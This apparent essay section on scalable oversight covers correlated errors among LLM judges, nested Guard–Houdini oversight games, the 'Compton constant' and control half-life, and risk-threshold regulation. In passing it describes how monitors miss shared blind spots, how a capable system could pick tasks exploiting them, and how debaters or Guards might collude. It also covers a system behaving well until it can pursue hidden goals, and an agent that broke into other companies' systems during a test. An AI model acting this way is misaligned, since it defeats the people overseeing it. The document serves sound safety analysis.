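AI systems also share errors outside ordinary chatbots and quizzes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the errors that a different kind of judging system made with confidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people.

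Shared errors limit an obvious improvement to the chain, which is to use several Guards at each step. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much independent information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges whose errors are unrelated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which gives about 2.2 judges. However many similar models joined the panel, the figure could not pass 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time.

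Kohli tested models on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Some of the shared errors may arise because the models read the instructions differently from people. Better ways of weighting the models' votes closed at most 11% of the gap between their actual performance and what independent votes would achieve, even when the weighting method could use the correct answers.

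Newer models overlap as well. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked panels to choose the better of two answers, with these results on 400 pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
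| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models from different companies made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They were still the most accurate panel, so greater independence does not always justify a loss of accuracy. Mixing strong and weak judges produced more independent evidence but a slightly less accurate majority vote.

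Shared errors affect a chain in opposite ways, depending on which models share them. If a Guard and its Houdini have the same blind spots, the Guard will miss mistakes it would make itself. Nesting may make this worse, because it replaces one contest between very different models with several between similar ones. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges. Different error rates partly explain the low figure, since two judges with error rates of 11% and 34% cannot have a correlation much above 0.5, but 0.07 is far below that limit.

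Overlap between the outcomes of different steps makes the formula too pessimistic. If two steps succeed with probabilities p and q, and their outcomes have correlation ρ, both succeed with probability

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

In the two-step example, each Guard wins 42.9% of the time, so the chain succeeds 18.4% of the time if the steps are independent, as above. With a correlation of 0.5 between the steps, it would succeed 30.6% of the time, because the two Guards would fail together more often. Engels and colleagues say only that dependencies between steps could "compound or attenuate errors", which is correct.

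An adversary can exploit a flaw that every Guard misses. Suppose one such kind of flaw is possible in a fifth of tasks, and each Guard catches 90% of flaws in the other tasks. Each Guard then wins 72% of its games on average. For three steps, the product formula gives a success rate of 37%, but the true rate is 58% if a single task, drawn at random, runs through the whole chain. If a capable Houdini can choose the task, it picks one with the shared blind spot and the Guards never win, a danger that cannot be measured from average win rates on random tasks.

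### Opposition on request

The games also assume that every player pursues the goal in its prompt. Debate protects a judge only if each debater gains by exposing the other's errors. Two copies of one advanced model might share an aim that conflicts with the judge's, and then neither would have a reason to object to the other's claims. The same could happen in a chain of oversight if a promoted Guard had more in common with the system it oversees than with the people who promoted it. The Guard's rating would then be irrelevant, because it measures how well the model performs when it tries.

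Engels and colleagues leave collusion aside but point to other debate designs that address some of these problems. Long-term deception is a separate danger. A system with its own goals might behave well until it expected to succeed in pursuing them. Its record until then would look the same as an honest system's, so a line fitted to the early results would not predict the change.

Using models from different developers might make collusion less likely, although the evidence on shared errors suggests that these models would be less independent than they appear. A weaker but well-understood model could also serve as an extra check. The MIT formula includes neither precaution, and it has no term for a player's motives.

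An unsigned comment under the online summary by Engels and colleagues asks whether debate is limited by the "alignment/deception resistance capability of this model". If the commenter meant the judge, both its alignment and its resistance to deception limit debate. The judges' line rises because stronger judges are harder to mislead, and the game assumes that the judge wants the right answer.

### Other studies of weak supervisors

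Before the MIT study, most experiments on scalable oversight tested debate. In studies published in 2023 and 2024, researchers gave the judge less information than the debaters or used a weaker model as the judge. They then measured whether the judge answered more accurately after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for a randomly chosen answer. Engels and colleagues copied their debate set-up from one of these studies, led by Zachary Kenton. They consider their results consistent with earlier findings that judges may do better when stronger models take part.

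Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that these studies measured the wrong thing. A judge who hears both sides will naturally do better than one who hears a single side that is wrong half the time. Judge accuracy can also be high with no oversight at all, because a judge who believed whatever a strong model chose to say would usually be right. Current models usually choose the correct answer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems.

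Their alternative is the agent score difference, which measures how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth:

log p(true) − log p(false)

p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after an AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after an AI has argued for that one. The score is the difference between their natural logarithms. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29, so the AI does better by arguing for the correct answer. If they are equal, arguing for the correct answer gives it no advantage. An oversight method with a high score would give developers a useful training signal, which the hand-over between steps requires.

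They tested several methods on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some of the stronger models had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate gave true answers the largest advantage over false ones, and the advantage grew when the debaters were more persuasive. In consultancy, where the judge questions a single adviser, the judge did worse than if it had decided alone. The judge in the MIT debate game always had an opposing debater to help it, and this result suggests that much of the benefit of debate comes from that opponent.

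Neither study found any sign that a judge does worse when both debaters improve together. When two identical debaters speak at the same time, the agent score difference measures the judge's accuracy, so a rising difference would appear on the MIT graphs as a Houdini line that slopes slightly downwards. Engels and colleagues found a flat line, and in their predictions they set slightly negative slopes to zero. The benchmark's results are therefore slightly more favourable to debate, but they come from one judge, five sets of debaters and easy questions. Like the MIT games, the benchmark also simulates honest and dishonest AI by prompting, a weakness its authors acknowledge.

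Theory suggests that debate should help most on harder problems. The original 2018 proposal predicts that extra rounds help only on questions that need several layers of claim and challenge, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think this may be why extra rounds made no difference in their test. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras later designed a version called doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest side can win with moderate computation even if the dishonest side uses vastly more. These theoretical results assume a judge who can reliably settle the small question left at the end. Engels and colleagues' ratings measure how far real models are from that ideal, on questions not designed to break down into smaller ones.

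The evidence for steep Guard lines is mixed. In Goel and colleagues' regressions, a model's real accuracy had about twice as much effect on the marks it received from a large Qwen judge as on those from a small one, so stronger judges assessed accuracy better. Hossain and colleagues found that the three frontier judges were 26 percentage points more accurate than the small open models on general comparisons. On safety-related comparisons, the lead was only 6 points, and the small models' majority vote was slightly better, at 69% against 68%. The 2026 study of nine monitors found no detectable link between general capability and monitoring skill, which also fits a flatter line. The slope depends on the task, as it did in the four games, and may be small for safety judgements.

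Kim and colleagues point out that a judge relying on its own knowledge will mark a correct answer wrong whenever it would have got the question wrong itself. The judges in their study consistently underrated models better than themselves and overrated weaker ones. An overseer like this would raise false alarms about a stronger system's best work, and the Backdoor Code game did not account for such false alarms.

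Human checking would remain necessary even with better statistics. Kohli cites a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the trusted human-labelled data needed by more than half. In nested oversight, the Guard is weaker than the Houdini at every step.

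## Calculated risk, expert estimates and the call for legal limits

Engels and colleagues wanted their oversight model to lead to an estimate of the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI, which they call the Compton constant. Tegmark has asked companies to calculate it before they build such a system, and he thinks the law should forbid AGI whose developers cannot give a figure.

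### The bomb and the atmosphere

The name comes from Arthur Compton, a physicist who led a laboratory in the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb project. By 1942 his colleague J. Robert Oppenheimer had considered whether a bomb might get hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea and burn the whole planet. Several physicists worked on the question, and the first test, Trinity, went ahead on 16 July 1945.

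The probability comes from a 1959 magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster exceeded about three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower.

Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal, and accounts differ on the number. They give it as less than 3 × 10^-5 (30 in a million), a bound ten times Buck's figure. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* and PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* both give one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure.

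The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced such a number. Compton never corrected Buck, so Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure. Kent also asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had probably made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

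A 1946 report by three of the physicists instead compared the energy that fusion would release in hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. They found that the losses were larger at every temperature. Where they lacked data, they chose the most dangerous assumption. They allowed for a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work.

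The physicists' argument that the Trinity test would not ignite the atmosphere was closer to the guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues propose, which holds within a written model of the world, than to an estimate of a probability. Bethe later wrote that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Trinity is therefore an awkward precedent for the Compton constant. The physicists could rule out the disaster because they understood the energy balance of hot air, and nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligent AI.

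### From a win rate to a half-life

In the MIT model, people keep control if the Guards win every step of the chain. The probability of losing control is therefore

p_C = 1 − p(n*)

where p(n*) is the Guards' chance of success with the best number of steps. Engels and colleagues blur this when they write that the win probability itself serves as an estimate of the chance that AI escapes. Taken literally, that would make the escape risk in Wargames 9.4% instead of 90.6%.

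The researchers do not give a value for superintelligence. They suggest first repeating the measurements in more realistic settings, such as training with human feedback or tests in which developers monitor an AI they assume to be hostile.

The constant covers one round of nested oversight, but companies would have to oversee new systems again and again. If rounds take place at intervals of τ, and any failure is permanent, the chance of still having control after time t is

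P(t) = (1 − p_C)^(t/τ)

Engels and colleagues define the control half-life as the time at which this chance falls to one half:

t_½ = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p_C)

With a 10% risk per round, the half-life is ln(1/2)/ln(0.9), or about 6.6 rounds. The chance of still having control is 53% after six rounds and 48% after seven. If a company releases a new system every six months, the half-life is a little over three years.

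| Risk per round | Half-life in rounds |
|---|---|
| 90.6% (the Wargames prediction) | 0.3 |
| 10% | 6.6 |
| 1% | 69 |
| Three in a million (Buck's figure) | 231,000 |

A half-life is a lenient measure, because the chance of disaster has already reached 50% after one half-life. To keep a 99% chance of control through 120 monthly rounds, or ten years, the risk per round would have to be below about one in 12,000.

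Engels and colleagues point out that policy can also change τ. Doubling the time between rounds doubles the half-life, as long as the longer wait does not make each new system a bigger jump in ability.

The formula requires the actual risk per round, and using an average of several guesses instead can give a wrong answer. Suppose people think their oversight is equally likely to have no risk or a 20% risk per round. The average is 10%, which the formula turns into a 12% chance of keeping control for 20 rounds. The correct answer is about 51%, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero and control is never lost. Over many rounds, the chance of keeping control depends mostly on whether the oversight method works at all.

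### Expert opinion and Tegmark's 90%

Engels and colleagues say that experts disagree widely about the probability of losing control. They cite Alan Turing and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as thinking it high enough to be the default outcome. They also cite Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who considers it negligible, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and has put it at 10% to 20%. The published estimates do not all concern the same event:

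| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | No number | Machines taking control "at some stage" |
| Hinton, 2024 | Over 50% as his own impression, 10–20% after weighing other people's views | Existential catastrophe from AI |
| LeCun, 2024 | Below 0.01% | Existential catastrophe from AI |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| AI researchers in a 2023 survey | Median 5%, mean 14.4% | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power within 100 years |
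| The four MIT games | 48–91% | Oversight failing once, at a gap of 400 points |

Turing's words, which Tegmark and Omohundro quote at the start of their 2023 paper, are a prediction from a general argument, made before anyone had built a powerful learning machine. Hinton, LeCun and Amodei know the technology well, but their figures are personal judgements with no published calculation to support them. Hinton's lower figure does not fit the description of loss of control as the default. The survey collected the opinions of researchers in the field and did not measure the risk itself.

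Tegmark also gave his own figure in 2025. PC Gamer, relaying a Guardian interview, reported that he had done calculations like Compton's and found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity. It reported the size of the figure accurately, since by the end of April 2025 Tegmark had publicly put the risk at more than 90%. But the MIT paper contains no such calculation for superintelligence. Its closest results are failure rates of 90.0% for Backdoor Code and 90.6% for Wargames, and the same model gives 48.3% for Debate. The 90% is best read as Tegmark's judgement, which the games may have influenced.

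A figure from the games has some advantages over a guess. Other researchers can repeat the measurement, find the faulty assumption and correct it, whereas nobody can check how LeCun arrived at 0.01%. But the games measure only part of what the experts were estimating. A simple way to break down the risk is

P(loss of control) = P(hostile AI) × P(oversight fails, if hostile) × P(failure is permanent)

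The games provide evidence only about the middle term, because the researchers instructed every Houdini to be hostile. Suppose that term is 90% and half of all failures are permanent. The risk is then 9% if 20% of superintelligent systems would be hostile, and 0.45% if only 1% would be. An expert who gives a single estimate of the risk has to take all three terms into account, however roughly.

The MIT figure deserves no more weight than a considered guess as an estimate of the risk of losing control, and the weaknesses of the games are a reason to give it less. It is more useful for comparing oversight methods, or for showing how quickly a method gets worse as the capability gap grows.

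### The comparison with drug approval

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro drew a comparison with drug approval. The developer of a potentially harmful AI would have to show that the system met safety standards agreed by society, as a drug company must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Their proof-checking hardware would enforce the standards automatically. They expected this to put the cost on those who sell the technology and to bring heavy private investment in safety research, as drug approval does for clinical trials.

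In a talk soon afterwards, Tegmark proposed that AGI without provable safety bounds, or "quantitative safety bounds at least", should be illegal. He noted that a company is not allowed to sell a drug if it cannot say what percentage of patients will suffer side effects.

The comparison with drug regulation supports a numerical limit on risk better than it supports requiring a proof of safety. Drug companies test a drug on a sample of patients and count the results, rather than proving mathematically that it is safe. If none of the 3,000 people in a trial has a particular side effect, its rate is probably below one in 1,000. Nobody can test a superintelligence this way, because a single failure might be permanent.

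*Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how governments might approve the most advanced AI systems, notes that the FDA can draw on more than a century of regulatory experience, including many cases of harm. AI has no comparable record. American rules for commercial space launches limit the expected number of casualties to 0.0001. The study describes it as unreasonable to expect such precision for AI, but acknowledges that better methods may be developed.

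The launch rule also shows how demanding a numerical limit could be. If losing control of AI would kill all eight billion people, an expected toll of 0.0001 would correspond to a probability of about one in 80 trillion. Kent reached a similar order of magnitude by calculating the risk of a global catastrophe that would be consistent with existing policy on radiation hazards. He found that it should be no more than about 10^-15 per year, even if nobody values future generations. No test of an AI system could demonstrate a rate that low, so a regulator would have to demand a proof, ban the system or accept a much higher risk.

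### Later campaigns

Tegmark's demands on companies became more specific in 2025. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he said in the interview that PC Gamer relayed. He said they had to calculate the percentage, and he thought that if several companies agreed on a standard calculation, it would create political pressure for all of them to comply.

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute called for a pause in developing powerful AI in a 2023 open letter. It also grades AI companies on safety. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that the institute's December 2025 index covered eight companies and gave few marks above a C, with Meta, DeepSeek and xAI among the worst. The categories included safety frameworks, risk assessment and current harms. The grades describe how companies behave and do not estimate how likely their systems are to escape control.

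By November 2025, Tegmark was urging companies not to race to build superintelligence, and to take the time needed to develop controllable tools instead.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an experimental agent had broken into other companies' systems during a test. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that AI systems now "have goals on their own" and can pursue them in the world. More than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies had called on the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" the development of the most advanced systems. Slower development would lengthen τ in the half-life formula, but the call does not depend on knowing p_C.

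### What rules and companies ask for

Governments and companies have adopted parts of this agenda, mostly without a numerical limit on risk. At the 2024 AI summit in South Korea, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable". They could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, by an estimate of risk or by the safeguards in place. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that companies were increasingly defining thresholds by capabilities. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, linked particular capabilities to safety measures. No company appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept.

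The numerical threshold in the European Union's AI Act is based on computing power rather than risk. The law treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must take measures in proportion to the severity and probability of the risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help them comply, asks them to estimate both but lets them do so in words instead of numbers.

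California came closer to compulsory audits in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of the largest developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their own framework for assessing catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe partly by numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. It sets no maximum probability for a catastrophe, so it specifies only the severity part of a risk threshold.

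Some companies have begun to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Certified Safe* describes a proposal to give every claim in such an argument a probability and combine these into a probability for the conclusion. If the conclusion needed ten independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, it would be about 90% likely. Anthropic published a pilot report in 2025 on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. Anthropic called the risk very low but not negligible, and did not express it as a probability.

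None of these rules or documents requires a mathematical proof that an AI system is safe, and none requires a developer to keep the probability of losing control below a stated figure.

### When a number misleads

Koessler and colleagues give reasons against making a risk limit a strict rule. Estimating AI risk is extremely hard, and a company that has to stay below a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. Choosing the limit also involves value judgements about benefits, the cost of safeguards and how to treat uncertainty.

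Physicists have gone wrong with such an estimate before. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, two groups calculated upper limits on the chance that it would create a hypothetical particle able to consume the Earth. One group's main limit was two in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and the group wrote that running it for 500 million years would be safe. That is 50 million ten-year periods, so the limit allowed a high probability of destroying the planet in that time.

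The other group described a limit of roughly one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but removed such remarks after Kent criticised them. The group still considered the theoretical arguments against a disaster convincing on their own. But Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original paper, and he knew of no attempt to have them reauthorised.

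Numerical risk estimates can also cause needless alarm. In 1975, 30 years after the test, the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited the figure of three in a million, which Compton may have invented, as evidence that a nuclear explosion might destroy the Earth. According to Inside Science, the director of Lawrence Livermore Laboratory told the US Department of Energy in a new assessment that this was completely impossible.

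A very low risk estimate also has to allow for the chance that the calculation is wrong. Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million risk of losing control, but there is a 1% chance that the method is faulty and the real risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about one in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the possible fault.

Advocates of quantifying risk can reply that companies already accept some risk whenever they release a system, and that leaving the level unstated does not reduce it. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to accept whatever risk it later finds. Kent also wanted limits agreed before an experiment, in a debate that included experts with no stake in the experiment.

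Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk limits to help decide which capabilities call for extra safeguards, and then rely mainly on tests of those capabilities. They think risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them, though the estimates could carry more weight as they become more reliable. They also think regulators should ultimately set the limits, because regulators have the most legitimacy to do so.

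For the Compton constant, that would mean giving bad results more weight than good ones. If a company's Guards miss nine attacks in ten, the company has reason to delay deployment even if the test is crude. If they catch 999 in 1,000, that result covers only the attacks in the test, and a superintelligent system might try others.
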